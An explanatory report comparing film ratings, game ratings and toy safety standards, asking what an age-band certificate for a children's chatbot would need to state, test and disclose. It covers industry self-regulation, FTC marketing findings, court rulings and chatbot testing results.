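# What film ratings, game ratings and toy safety standards teach about certifying AI for children

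## The three systems, and what a certificate for a chatbot would be

Film ratings, video game ratings and toy safety standards help families choose products that suit their children's ages. A rating is a published judgement of the age a product suits. Depending on the country, it may be advice or may bind sellers. A toy standard sets physical and chemical requirements that a toy must meet before anyone may sell it. Certification is stricter than a rating. It is a decision, made before release, that a product has passed stated tests for a stated age band, such as 9 to 12. Toys come fairly close to being certified in this sense, but chatbots, the conversational AI programs that most American children have now tried, do not. It is hard to say whether they could be, because a chatbot writes new text for every user.

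### What a parent sees

An American parent who looks up a film finds its rating (G, PG, PG-13, R or NC-17), a definition of that rating and, for anything above G, a content descriptor, a short label giving the reasons for the rating. The raters write a new descriptor for each film, and the wording is more exact than it looks. According to the official *Ratings Guide*, "brief strong language" on a PG-13 film usually means one use of the F-word. The Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the big studios, runs the system, which the industry set up as an alternative to government censorship. A board of parents watches each film in full and votes for the rating they think most American parents would give it, according to the board's *Frequently asked questions*. Submission is voluntary, but the association's members submit every film they release in cinemas.

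The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) uses ages more directly: U, PG, 12A or 12, 15, 18, and R18 for explicit sex films. According to the BBFC's *Our Age Ratings*, a U film should be unlikely to unsettle a four-year-old, and a PG film should generally not unsettle a child of about eight. A rating's legal force depends on how the film is released. The BBFC's *What We Do* says the board classifies discs under the Video Recordings Act 1984, streamed video under a voluntary scheme, and cinema films on behalf of the local authorities that license cinemas. Councils can overrule the board's cinema ratings, and some changed *Mrs. Doubtfire* from a 12 to a PG, according to the BBFC's *Film ratings*.

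Video games in North America carry age ratings from the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), an industry body. The ESRB's *Ratings Guide* lists five main grades: Everyone, Everyone 10+, Teen (13 and up), Mature 17+ and Adults Only 18+. The label also has content descriptors and "interactive elements", which are notices about purchases, location sharing or contact with other users. The interactive elements don't affect the age grade. The system is formally voluntary, but every console maker requires a rating, according to the ESRB's *Ratings*.

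Pan European Game Information (PEGI) grades games 3, 7, 12, 16 or 18, and more than 35 countries use these grades, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). The older criteria concern content. For example, realistic-looking violence gets a 16, according to PEGI's *What do the labels mean?*. Since June 2026, PEGI has also graded newly submitted games on purchases, paid random items (loot boxes), pressure to come back to the game, and open communication (PEGI, 2026). Video Games Chronicle's *All games with loot boxes in them will be rated minimum PEGI* (2026) reported that a game with loot boxes now gets at least a 16, a game that punishes players for staying away gets at least a 12, and a game whose chat has no blocking or reporting gets an 18. Under the American rules, the same unprotected chat would get a notice but would not change the age grade. The European approach looks like the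 better starting point for chatbots, because the interaction is the whole product.

Apps get much lighter treatment. A developer publishing on Google Play or a console store fills in one questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), a group of rating bodies. According to the ESRB, the system then immediately assigns a rating for each territory, free of charge. Nobody examines the app first, and doing so would probably be impractical, since IARC says the system has rated more than 19 million games and apps. Staff at the rating bodies monitor the ratings afterwards and correct mistakes, according to IARC. Apple's iOS store and the PC games store Steam are not part of the PEGI system.

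A toy's packaging usually has an age grade, such as 3+, and sometimes a choking warning. The grade may well be there because of parts small enough to choke a toddler, although parents often read it as a guide to difficulty. The US rules behind it are ASTM F963, a standard from the private body ASTM International that Congress made mandatory in 2008. Toys for children of 12 and under need third-party testing, by a laboratory that the maker does not own or control, or one that is protected from the maker's influence. The maker then issues a written certificate, which parents rarely see. In Europe, the letters CE on a toy are the maker's statement that it meets EU safety law, though many parents take them for an official seal of approval. Where recognised European standards cover all the hazards, the maker may do its own checking, which is known as self-declaration. Otherwise, an outside body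 has to examine the toy.

### Four jobs

People who call for "age ratings for AI" may mean any of four things. The first is a label, so that parents know what a product contains. The second is a test before sale, which can keep a product off the market. The third is a restriction on who may buy or enter, enforced by a cashier, an usher or an app store. The fourth is a control that parents set themselves, such as a console setting that blocks games above a chosen rating. Film ratings, game ratings and toy safety standards divide these jobs very differently.

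| System | Label | Test before sale | Limit on buyers | Control for parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US film ratings | Letter, descriptor | Parents watch the film | Most cinemas, by policy | None |
| BBFC | Age, content advice | Board views the film | Law, for cinemas and discs | None |
| ESRB | Age, descriptors, notices | Raters review publisher's material | Shop and console policy | Console settings |
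| PEGI | Age, descriptors | Administrators check publisher's material | Varies; UK law for discs | Console settings |
| IARC | Age, descriptors, notices | None; checks come later | App store filters | Store and device settings |
| ASTM F963 | Age grade, warnings | Outside laboratory | None | None |
| CE marking | CE mark, warnings | Maker or outside body | None | None |

Toys face the strictest tests, but a child of any age may buy them. Films and games face less strict tests, but some places limit who can buy them. In Britain, it is a crime to sell a PEGI 12, 16 or 18 game to a child below that age, while the 3 and 7 ratings are only advice, according to the trading standards guide Business Companion's *Video recordings and games for sale and hire*. The law covers only physical copies. The government considered extending the labelling rules to online games in 2019 but has not done so, mostly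 because publishers already comply voluntarily, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

Chatbot apps already carry age ratings without having been tested. On Google Play, PPC Land, an advertising trade site, found a Teen rating on Character.AI and Talkie, each with 50 million downloads. Both are companion chatbots, meaning conversational AI able to sustain a social relationship with a user. An app named "Sexy Chatbot X - No Filter AI" was rated Everyone. Google warns users that its content ratings do not tell them whether an app is designed for a specific age. The ESRB's criteria for social media apps help explain how chatbots get such ratings. A social media app generally gets a Teen rating as long as its community guidelines prohibit nudity and graphic violence, so the rating depends on the company's written rules rather than on what a teenager sees in the app. Apple tells developers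 to count AI assistants and chatbot functions when they fill in its own questionnaire, as PPC Land's *Apple updates App Store age ratings system with granular controls* reported, but developers still supply the answers.

Parental controls can also fail, regardless of a product's label. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a mode of its chatbot for users aged 13 to 17 that builds on earlier parental controls and includes alerts to parents about dangerous conversations. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. None of the new accounts triggered an alert, and alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of such conversations. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews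 media for families, and gets some of its funding from companies whose products it assesses.

### How many children use chatbots

In March 2026, 67% of American children aged 9 to 17 had used an AI chatbot, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children. The share was 58% at ages 9 to 12, 71% at 13 to 15 and 77% at 16 and 17. The polling firm SSRS invited the children through parents on its regular panel. The children answered online, so some may have had a parent nearby. The result for teenagers agrees with a Pew Research Center survey, in which nearly two-thirds of 13- to 17-year-olds had used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily (Jungco, *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows*, 2026).

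The youngest users are a problem for the industry because the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute's October summary of a second national survey, reports that 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used one. The total for ages 9 to 12 was nearly half, lower than the 58% from March, probably because the later survey asked about free time and so left out schoolwork. On either figure, an age limit in the terms of service is not keeping many children out.

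Some of this use is personal. Common Sense Media found that 57% of children who use AI had asked it about their health or body, and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. Of the chatbot users, 17% had come across something they felt "wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age". Only a third of those had told a trusted adult about the latest occasion, though that figure is rough because it is based on about 140 children. Older systems rely partly on parents' complaints to find their mistakes, and the figure still suggests that such complaints would miss a good deal.

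### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function whose settings come from training on huge amounts of text and then from further training towards replies that its makers prefer. It generates each reply rather than choosing one from a set of approved answers. The software first combines the maker's hidden instructions, the conversation so far, perhaps notes from earlier conversations, and the child's new message into one input. The model uses this input to compute a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the input and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

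If token *i* has score *s*ᵢ, the usual formula gives it a probability of exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. *T*, the "temperature", is a number the operator sets. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, they are about 87%, 12% and just under 2%. A lower temperature makes the replies more predictable, but the less likely tokens remain possible.

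Two children who type the same question into a chatbot can get different answers, and so can one child who asks twice. Each word of a reply becomes part of the input for the words after it, so one different word early on can lead to a different answer. Even with the randomness in word choice turned off, two children can get different answers because their earlier conversations with the chatbot will rarely be the same. Makers often add filters, which are separate programs that check messages or replies and block some of them, but filters also make errors.

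A film rater can watch every minute of a film, but a chatbot's replies do not exist until someone asks for them. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) concludes that this makes pre-screening "impossible". That is true of individual replies, but a certifier can still test a sample. Toy laboratories do this, and they can apply the result to the remaining toys because toys from one production line are nearly identical. Chatbot replies vary more, so a sample can show how often something goes wrong but cannot rule out future failures.

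A chatbot also responds to the child. A film shows every viewer the same frightening scene, but a chatbot's next message depends on what the child has just confided, and a lonely 10-year-old may draw out replies that no tester thought to look for. Online games are the closest of the older products, because other players are also unpredictable. PEGI could not grade the chat itself, so it graded the safeguards around it.

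The maker can change a chatbot after release, overnight and for everyone at once. ChatGPT for Teens, for example, is a bundle of settings, instructions, filters and interface features that OpenAI switches on for accounts it believes belong to teenagers, not a separate app or model. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same set of more than 4,000 prompts shortly before the launch and again afterwards. The chatbot still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but some other protections got worse, even though OpenAI had advertised the update as making the product safer for teenagers. Games also change through updates after release, but a film on disc stays as the raters saw it. Being able to update a chatbot also lets its maker fix a fault in hours, while a toy company has to recall a dangerous product from people's homes.

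### A certificate for ages 9 to 12

Age-graded certification of a chatbot would mean that somebody decides, before release, that a particular version has passed stated tests for a stated age band. Imagine a chatbot called Acorn with a certificate for ages 9 to 12. To mean anything, the certificate would have to state at least the following:

- the exact product: which model, which hidden instructions and filters, and whether voice, images and memory were on during the tests
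- the age band, and the method of age assurance (any way of establishing or estimating a user's age) that puts a child into the certified mode
- the uses it covers, say homework and general questions, and those it does not, say companionship
- the tests: how many single questions, how many multi-turn tests, which judge a whole conversation and not one reply, and in which languages
- a score and a pass mark for each kind of harm separately, so that good marks for bad language cannot make up for bad marks on self-harm
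- the rate of over-refusal, meaning how often Acorn turned away a harmless or useful request, such as a question about puberty
- the parental controls that were on, and whether they worked
- who did the testing and who paid for it
- an expiry date, and the changes to the product that would end the certificate sooner
- where a parent or child can report a bad reply, and who can withdraw the certificate

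Almost none of this would fit in a film's rating box, so parents would presumably see a short label, with the rest in a separate report, like the test report for a toy.

Several of these lines involve hard choices that are easy to miss. One is where to set the pass mark. The Youth AI Safety Institute uses a threshold of 95% for the harms it treats as most severe, so a chatbot that just met it could still mishandle one in twenty of those tests. Another is how to handle age assurance, because a certificate for the children's mode does not protect a child who is using the adult mode. In the institute's tests, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen mode, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. For ages 9 to 12, the makers of the best-known chatbots officially have no product to certify, since their terms exclude these children, although large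 numbers of them already use the chatbots.

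## Who runs the three systems, and what pressures act on them

A chatbot's certificate would have to show who tested the chatbot and who paid for the testing. American film and game companies pay to have their own products rated, and their trade bodies choose who runs the ratings. This is self-regulation, in which an industry's own body writes and enforces the rules. Hollywood and the game publishers adopted it because they expected politicians to step in otherwise. American toy makers started with a voluntary standard and later became subject to a law.

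### From local censors to film ratings

In 1907 Chicago gave its police chief the power to review films before release, with no exception for artistic merit. By the mid-1920s several states and many cities had censors of their own, according to Piepenburg's *Not Yet Rated* (2018). The studios formed a trade association in 1922 to prevent more censorship, and hired Will Hays, the US Postmaster General, to run it. In 1927 the association circulated a list of subjects to avoid, including nudity, childbirth and ridicule of the clergy. Producers largely ignored the list and submitted only 21% of their scripts for review in 1929.

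The studios adopted a fuller code in 1930, the Hays Code, and enforced it loosely until Catholic groups threatened boycotts. From 1934 the association refused its seal of approval to films that broke the code, and the studios agreed not to distribute films without a seal. Five studios also owned 70% of the first-run cinemas in the major cities, so a film without a seal could be shown almost nowhere. *Moral Regulation and Cultural Production*, which uses foreign films as a comparison group, finds that American films' compliance rose sharply after 1935 and stayed high for two decades. Since the code had existed since 1930, the boycott threat and the studios' control of cinemas probably caused most of the rise.

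The courts then weakened the private and public controls. A 1948 antitrust ruling ended the studios' control of cinemas, a 1952 ruling gave films free-speech protection, and a 1965 ruling made censors justify their bans. In 1968 the Supreme Court struck down a Dallas film board's standards as too vague, but added that a state may restrict what children see even where it cannot restrict adults. Jack Valenti, by then the association's president, believed that as many as forty local boards were ready to classify films by age.

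The industry announced its own age ratings that November. *The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America* describes them as "a holding action" against outside censorship. The association had planned only three grades (G, M and R) and wanted to leave the rest to parents, according to *An Overview of the Entertainment Media Industries*, a history that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, published in 2000. The association added an adults-only grade, the X, under pressure from cinema owners, who feared that parents would sue them under local laws.

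### The ESRB and a rival that failed

Video games went through the same process much faster. On 9 December 1993, two Senate subcommittees opened hearings on violent games. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herbert Kohl had proposed a federal council to oversee "voluntary" warnings. Shortly before the hearings, the industry announced that the rival console makers Sega and Nintendo would work together on ratings. Console game companies formed a trade association in April 1994, and the ESRB began work in September.

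Makers of PC software backed a different body, the Recreational Software Advisory Council. They set it up outside any trade association because, as their lawyer told Congress, a ratings programme needs independence to be credible. Publishers answered a detailed questionnaire under oath, and a computer program turned the answers into scores for violence, sex and language, but didn't recommend an age. By the end of 1999 only one publisher still used the system, according to the *Overview*. This is a discouraging precedent for an independent AI certifier, although the council may have failed for other reasons, since the ESRB offered parents an age rating and had the console companies' support.

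### How the toy standard became law

Congress made the toy standard binding after a series of recalls in 2007. It could regulate toys more freely than films or games, because a limit on lead in paint does not restrict anyone's speech.

Toy makers still have some influence. ASTM International writes the standard through committees that include manufacturers, and each maker picks and pays the laboratory that tests its toys. A film studio, by contrast, can't shop around for a lenient rating board because there is only one. As a check on toy laboratories, the government's Consumer Product Safety Commission decides which of them may do the tests and can withdraw its acceptance.

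### Money, appointments and appeals

According to the Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), fees from producers and distributors fund the film rating board. The fee depends on the film's production cost and the company's yearly income from distribution, so the board earns no more for a PG-13 than for an R.

The head of the association appoints the board's chair, with the agreement of the president of the cinema owners' association. The chair selects the raters, who serve for up to seven years at the chair's discretion. Raters cannot have any other ties to the entertainment industry. The board keeps most of their names secret to protect them from pressure. Individual raters are therefore fairly well insulated from the studios, but the chair is not.

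Appeals favour the industry even more. Only a film's producer or distributor can appeal, and only for the next less restrictive rating, so a parent who thinks a rating is too lenient cannot. The appeals panel consists mostly of people from studios and cinema chains. Organisations from outside the business can have at most four votes, and the rules would allow a hearing without any of them. Some safeguards limit the industry's influence: nobody may judge a film in which their company has an interest, the studio may not argue that the rating will cost it money, and overturning a rating takes two-thirds of the votes. Appeals are also rare. According to figures from 2010 that Piepenburg cites, studios appealed the ratings of fewer than a dozen of the 800 to 900 films rated each year, and won about a third of those appeals.

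The association's chief executive and the president of the cinema owners' association can revoke a rating, for instance if a studio releases a different cut from the one the board saw. Their decision is final, and the studio must withdraw every rated copy from cinemas. Their power comes from the contract the studio signs and the registered trademarks on the rating symbols, not from a statute.

A company outside the association may release a film unrated, but it will struggle to find cinemas to show it. In 1981, members of the cinema owners' association, which then covered about 85% of American cinemas, refused to show unrated films.

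The ESRB has a similar structure. Under the plan the industry gave Congress in 1994, the trade association's board would choose the director, and the director would choose the raters, whose names the industry would not know. Publishers pay a fee for each game. A publisher that dislikes its rating can change the game and resubmit it, or appeal to a panel that includes other publishers and retailers. The ESRB's penalties look tougher than Hollywood's. A publisher that hides content risks a fine of up to $1 million and a recall. The console makers' rule also leaves publishers little choice but to get a rating.

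### What a restrictive rating costs

An R rating keeps out anyone under 17 who comes without an adult, and children make up about a third of cinemagoers. On average, a PG-13 film earns 76% more than an R film, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *PG or Not PG*. That figure surely overstates how much the rating itself reduces earnings, because the two groups also differ in kind of film and budget. A restriction can also attract some viewers. In *The antecedents and consequences of restrictive age based ratings*, Leenders and Eliashberg (2011) weigh that attraction against the "tainted fruit" effect, their term for the loss of audience.

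The loss is much clearer with NC-17, because nobody 17 or under may enter, even with a parent. The rating replaced the X in 1990, after pornographers had adopted the X, which the association had never trademarked. NC-17 inherited the stigma, and of the 677 films the board rated in 1999, 70% got an R and none got an NC-17. An Adults Only rating hurts a game at least as much, because the console makers won't allow such games on their machines and most large shops won't stock them.

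Studios also sometimes want a stricter rating for commercial reasons. They have long thought a G rating signals that a film is for small children, and the makers of *Popeye* (1980) added a swear word to avoid it.

The most profitable film is therefore often one that stops just short of a stricter rating. A studio can cut a scene and resubmit as often as it likes, and a powerful one can also complain. In 1975 the head of United Artists objected fiercely to an R for *Rollerball*, which by one estimate stood to lose $5 million without a PG. Richard Heffner, who chaired the rating board, would have given the film an X. The film kept its R, but Heffner concluded that self-interest outweighed self-restraint in the association. He left disillusioned after two decades in the job and joined the calls for reform.

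David Waguespack and Olav Sorenson provide the best statistical evidence of favouritism in *The Ratings Game*. They compared films with the same level of content and found that those from the association's members got more lenient ratings than those from independent distributors. Films with well-connected producers and directors also got more lenient ratings. Waguespack's business school reported that directors with a history of R-rated films got stricter ones (Smith School, 2010). These findings don't prove that studios pressure raters, and Sorenson has suggested that the raters may simply be star-struck.

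In a 2014 draft summarised by Piepenburg, the economists Ryan Lampe and Shaun McRae found that the board was stricter with members' films overall, but more lenient with those that appealed strongly to teenagers, where a restrictive rating would cost the most. The two studies disagree about how the board treats members in general, so the safer conclusion is that some profitable films get favourable treatment.

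### What the FTC found in the marketing plans

An accurate rating does little good if the company advertises the product to the children the rating is meant to exclude. In June 1999 President Clinton asked the FTC whether entertainment companies were doing this. The agency studied films rated R for violence, music with explicit-content labels and games rated Mature for violence, and read the companies' internal marketing plans. The FTC's *Commission Calls for Additional Industry Steps to Improve Existing Rating Systems* reported the results in September 2000.

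| Product | Number studied | Aimed at under-17s | Plan said so expressly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 44 | 35 (80%) | 28 (64%) |
| Music | 55 | 55 (100%) | 15 (27%) |
| Games | 118 | 83 (70%) | 60 (51%) |

The FTC quoted one marketing plan for a violent R-rated film whose stated goal was "to find the elusive teen target audience", meaning 12- to 18-year-olds. Where a plan named no age, the agency inferred the target age from where the company meant to advertise, such as magazines with mostly under-17 readers. Unlike the explicit statements, these inferences leave some room for dispute.

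The FTC asked for stronger self-regulation and proposed no law, because the Constitution protects these products as speech. But Vice-President Al Gore, who was running for president, said he would seek new regulations unless the industries adopted the FTC's recommendations within six months, according to Internet Scout's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2000).

The FTC (2001) reported that by April 2001 film and game companies had made some progress, while record companies had not visibly responded. In December it reviewed plans for six violent R-rated films and found no express targeting of under-17s. That was a quick change, although companies that expected the agency to read their plans also had a good reason to stop putting such targeting in writing.

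The companies' conduct changed less. In 2007 the FTC found that studios had advertised 18 of 20 films on websites where more than a third of the audience was under 17. The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) again found no express targeting of children in the plans for R-rated films, but found that studios were promoting PG-13 films to young children through children's cable channels, food and toys. One studio had done market research on children as young as 7. Studios were also selling unrated DVD versions of their films, which outsold the rated versions by as much as eight to one.

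The game industry improved most and had the best rules of the three, but it still seems to have needed an outsider to check on them. The ESRB's code forbade companies to aim Mature games at teenagers or Teen games at children under 13, and backed this with fines. The film association had no equivalent rule. In 2007 the FTC suggested that the ESRB was not properly enforcing its limit on website advertising, which already allowed ads on sites where up to 45% of the audience was under 17. By 2009 there were far fewer such ads.

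### Ratings with the state behind them

The United States is unusual in keeping government out of film ratings. In a 1996 survey of 31 countries, only three had ratings entirely independent of government, according to Piepenburg. Many of the others use co-regulation, in which an industry body runs the system under powers or supervision set by law.

The Dutch system, Kijkwijzer, leaves the most to companies. Trained staff at the broadcaster or distributor answer a questionnaire about the film or programme, and software calculates the age rating from the answers. Government and industry jointly fund the scheme, and the national media regulator supervises it. By law, a broadcaster that doesn't join may show only material suitable for all ages, which gives broadcasters a reason to join.

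In Germany, the film industry runs the FSK and the game industry supports the USK, but representatives of the federal states take part in both bodies' decisions and issue the ratings in the states' name. Shops and cinemas must obey the age limits. Nobody may sell an unrated film or boxed game to minors, which gives companies a stronger reason to submit their products than anything in American law does.

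The British film industry set up the BBFC in 1912 in response to local censors, and the American ratings began for a similar reason. The BBFC's disc ratings now have the force of law. A separate body designated by the government rates games using PEGI's criteria and can refuse a rating. Members of the British public can also ask the local licensing authority to reconsider a film's rating, a remedy American parents lack.

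In Australia and Sweden, government agencies rate films. Australia's board can refuse to classify a film, which keeps it out of cinemas, and it sometimes consults psychologists or focus groups. In Sweden, a distributor needs a rating only if it wants to admit children under 15. Appeals there go to a court that includes one member with expertise in film and one in behavioural science, rather than to a panel of studio and cinema executives.

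State involvement does not remove the pressure to be lenient. Films with strong teenage appeal get milder ratings abroad too, though Lampe and McRae found the American board especially lenient when such films were violent. They estimated that adopting Britain's stricter approach would cut American film revenue by 1.7% and audiences' exposure to violence by nearly as much. If that is right, the choice of regulator matters, but less than both sides tend to suggest.

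### Why American game ratings stayed voluntary

In 2005 players unlocked a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, which the ESRB had rated Mature, and several senators responded with bills. Hillary Clinton, Joseph Lieberman and Evan Bayh proposed the Family Entertainment Protection Act, which would have fined shops for selling Mature or Adults Only games to minors. In 2006 Sam Brownback proposed the Truth in Video Game Rating Act, which would have required the ESRB to review a game's entire content before rating it, instead of relying on material chosen by the publisher. Neither bill passed, and Brownback's failed again when he reintroduced it in 2007.

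In 2005, California passed a law banning the sale of violent games to under-18s, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. A judge blocked the law before it took effect, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*.

The Court treated games as protected speech, like books and films. California therefore had to show a compelling need for the law and a close fit between the law and that need. It showed neither. The state had left other violent media alone, including Saturday morning cartoons, which made the justices doubt its stated purpose. The ban also covered children whose parents had no objection to the games. The success of the ESRB's voluntary ratings also weighed against replacing them, since the Court noted that they already did much of what parents needed. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that only a "modest gap"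 remained, and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, quotes that passage to defend self-regulation.

Some age limits are still allowed under *Brown*. In 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law requiring certain websites with sexually explicit content to verify users' ages, applying a less demanding test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025). FIRE, a free-speech group, argues that the decision applies only to material that is legally obscene for minors and leaves *Brown* intact. On that reading, an American law against sexual roleplay between chatbots and children would be more likely to survive a court challenge than one against violent stories.

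### Does self-regulation need a threat?

Defenders of self-regulation say that it is faster than law, uses the industry's expertise and prevents state censorship. The argument about speed is strong, because the ESRB was running about nine months after the first Senate hearing, while California's law spent more than five years in court and never took effect. The argument about expertise is weaker, at least for films, because Valenti chose ordinary parents over social scientists as raters.

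The record on censorship is mixed. The example of Chicago's police chief is a good argument against government raters, but the Hays Code was private, and the list it was based on banned any depiction of relationships between races. *Moral Regulation and Cultural Production* also finds that protagonists became less likely to be women or working class under the code. A private body is also harder to challenge because the First Amendment restrains only the government, as FindLaw's *When Self Censorship Is Worse Than Censorship by the Government* points out. Hilden (2007) reports in *The Documentary "This Film Is Not Yet Rated" Raises an Interesting Question* that the free-speech lawyer Martin Garbus has said he would rather have government film ratings.

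A common criticism is that self-regulation works only while there is a credible threat of legislation. The founding histories mostly support this. The record industry, for comparison, faced Senate hearings in 1985, but the committee's chairman said he was not considering legislation. Record companies agreed to a warning label, but each company decided which of its albums needed one. They standardised the label only in 1990, when about a third of the states were considering bills. Game companies, facing a federal bill, created a rating board. In these cases, industries conceded more when the threat was stronger, although record companies also had far more releases to judge.

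Chemical companies provide similar evidence. American firms voluntarily cut emissions between 1988 and 1992 under threat of regulation, but members of the industry's own safety programme improved more slowly than non-members, according to research that Piepenburg cites.

What happened after *Brown* is harder to reconcile with the criticism. The ruling removed most of the legal threat to game companies, but they didn't let the system decay. The FTC's undercover child shoppers bought Mature games about as rarely in 2013 as in 2011, and console makers still require ratings.

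The threat of legislation seems to explain why industries set up rating bodies and change their practices after a scandal better than it explains why those bodies last. Film and game ratings have lasted because cinemas and console makers, which would face parents' anger, refuse most unrated products. A chatbot company can reach children through its own website, so a voluntary scheme for chatbots would lack this support unless app stores, schools or device makers refused uncertified ones.

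## How films and games get their ratings

American film raters watch a whole film before they rate it. The ESRB's raters rate a boxed game from a form and a video that the publisher prepares. Software rates most downloadable games and apps before any human rater has seen them. When raters see less of a product themselves, the system depends more on makers to disclose what is in it, and on penalties for makers that don't.

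### A film with one swear word too many

Suppose a studio wants a PG-13 for a comedy about a school trip in which a teacher says the F-word twice, both times in anger. Under the Motion Picture Association's rules, the studio can ask the chair of the rating board to look at the script or a few scenes in advance and suggest a likely rating. The raters ignore that advice when they judge the film. They judge only finished films, and the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA), the division of the association that includes the board, asks studios not to send works in progress.

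A group of raters, including at least one senior rater, watches the film. Each fills in a ballot before the discussion starts, which should make it harder for a confident colleague to sway the rest. They then agree on a rating and fill in a second ballot, listing the content that led them to it. The chair or a senior rater uses these lists to write the content descriptor. A descriptor covers only content strong enough to earn the rating, so an R film labelled "sexual content" may also contain PG-13 violence that the label leaves out.

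Most of the criteria leave room for judgement. For example, violence in a PG-13 film should generally not be both realistic and "extreme or persistent". The rule on swearing is unusually exact. A film that uses the F-word once as an expletive gets at least a PG-13, and a film that uses it more than once, or even once in a sexual sense, gets an R. The film can still get a PG-13 if two-thirds of the raters decide in a special vote that most parents would accept that rating, perhaps because the words are easy to miss.

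The studio can cut one of the words and resubmit. The board may make the studio wait between versions, because raters who see the same scenes repeatedly may become less sensitive to them. The studio can also appeal, for a tenth of the original rating fee, but it must normally do so at least 25 working days before the film opens. It gets one appeal per version and two in total. The appeals panel may overturn a rating only if it is "clearly erroneous", which is hard to show when the rating is a judgement about what most parents think.

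CARA (2024) reports that filmmakers usually appeal fewer than five ratings a year, out of 500 to 600 films. According to CARA, *The 15:17 to Paris* lost its R rating on appeal in 2017, while *Infinity Pool* kept its NC-17 in 2022 because the vote was tied and the appeal needed two-thirds to succeed.

Once the studio accepts a rating, every copy it releases must be identical to the one the raters saw. The board may keep a copy to check. If the studio recuts the film and gets a different rating, it has to withdraw the original from cinemas, normally for at least 90 days, before it can show the new version. If a distributor breaks the rules, the association can also suspend it from the rating system for up to 90 days, which would delay its other films too.

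### A boxed game

Games are much harder than films to view in full. In 2006 the ESRB's president, Patricia Vance, told Congress that some take more than 100 hours to finish and would need expert players. The ESRB therefore puts the burden on the publisher.

According to ESRB's *Ratings Process*, a game's publisher submits a questionnaire and a video. The questionnaire covers violence, sex, language, gambling and other relevant content, as well as context, how much control the player has, and what the game rewards. The video shows typical play, missions and story scenes, along with the most extreme content in the game. If the goriest scene in a fantasy adventure comes 40 hours in, the publisher has to include it, even though a rater who played for a day would probably never reach it.

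ESRB staff check that the submission is complete and sometimes play an unfinished version of the game. At least three trained raters then watch the submitted video. According to ESRB, raters typically have some experience with children but need not be parents. They discuss the game and recommend an age rating, content descriptors and any notices about interactive features. Staff may compare the result with the ratings of similar games before confirming it. The publisher can accept the rating or change the game and resubmit it. After release, ESRB testers may play the game to check that the publisher disclosed everything.

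PEGI's process involves more work before release. Its ratings come from NICAM in the Netherlands and the Games Rating Authority in Britain, whose staff play the games as well as reading the publisher's answers. This account comes from Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI* (2026), the notes of a briefing for European online safety groups. According to the same notes, PEGI now licenses about 1,500 games a day, roughly as many as it once licensed in a year, so staff can't check every game this way.

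### How a questionnaire becomes a rating

The IARC questionnaire handles most of that volume. After a developer answers it, a separate algorithm for each rating body converts the answers into a local rating, so the same answers can produce different ratings in Europe, North America and Australia. The app stores pay for the system through licence fees, according to IARC.

In a post on the trade site Game Developer, one developer described filling in the rating form for his game, in which the player had to stop a bear from eating children. The game had a cartoon style and a little unrealistic blood, and it was rated PEGI 18 on Google Play. He thought the main cause was his honest answer to a question about violence, that some children would almost certainly get eaten. He answered no to a follow-up question about whether the game rewarded the player for the violence, but this evidently did not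 lower the rating. He complained that the form seemed to be written as if the player were the attacker, with no way to explain that the player was trying to prevent the attack.

A human rater would have seen the difference at once, but might still have objected to children being eaten. The example also shows that an honest developer can do worse than a careless one, since a vaguer answer might well have earned a lower rating. According to Google, a rating body can override the software's rating after a review, and a developer can appeal to that body. The store can reject or remove an app whose developer misrepresented its content.

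Rating bodies check only a small fraction of the ratings that the IARC system produces. In the year to June 2025, IARC made 394,619 rating decisions for Australia, while the country's own board made 829, according to Australian Classification's *Classification Board and Classification Review Board annual reports 2024-25*. Officials checked about 4,600 of the IARC decisions, or just over 1%. They concentrated on riskier types of game, such as shooters and simulated gambling, and changed the rating or content advice in most cases.

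### Netflix applies the British ratings itself

Netflix has a similar arrangement with the BBFC for films and series, but with a regular audit. Netflix tags its titles for content such as violence and swearing, and an algorithm turns the tags into a British age rating, as TVBEurope reported when the pilot began. The BBFC sets the standards, trains Netflix's staff and audits a proportion of the ratings each month. The agreement began in February 2019, and by the end of 2020 every film and series on the British service had a BBFC rating. In 2024 they extended the deal until late 2028, according to the BBFC.

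The BBFC says in its announcements that the audits ensure accuracy, but gives no figure there for how often the auditors agree with Netflix. Australian Classification published such a figure for Netflix's separate Australian tool in *Monitoring program for the Netflix Classification Tool 2018–19* (2019). The national board watched 66 titles picked at random from the tool's 2018 decisions and gave 74% of them the same rating as the tool. The tool had been stricter than the board for 20% and more lenient for 6%.

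That is a decent result for parents, who probably mind an overly strict rating less than a lenient one. The short content warnings were a bigger problem. The board replaced 80% of the tool's decisions, mostly to reword the warnings rather than change the age rating. The British tool follows different guidelines, so its record could be better or worse.

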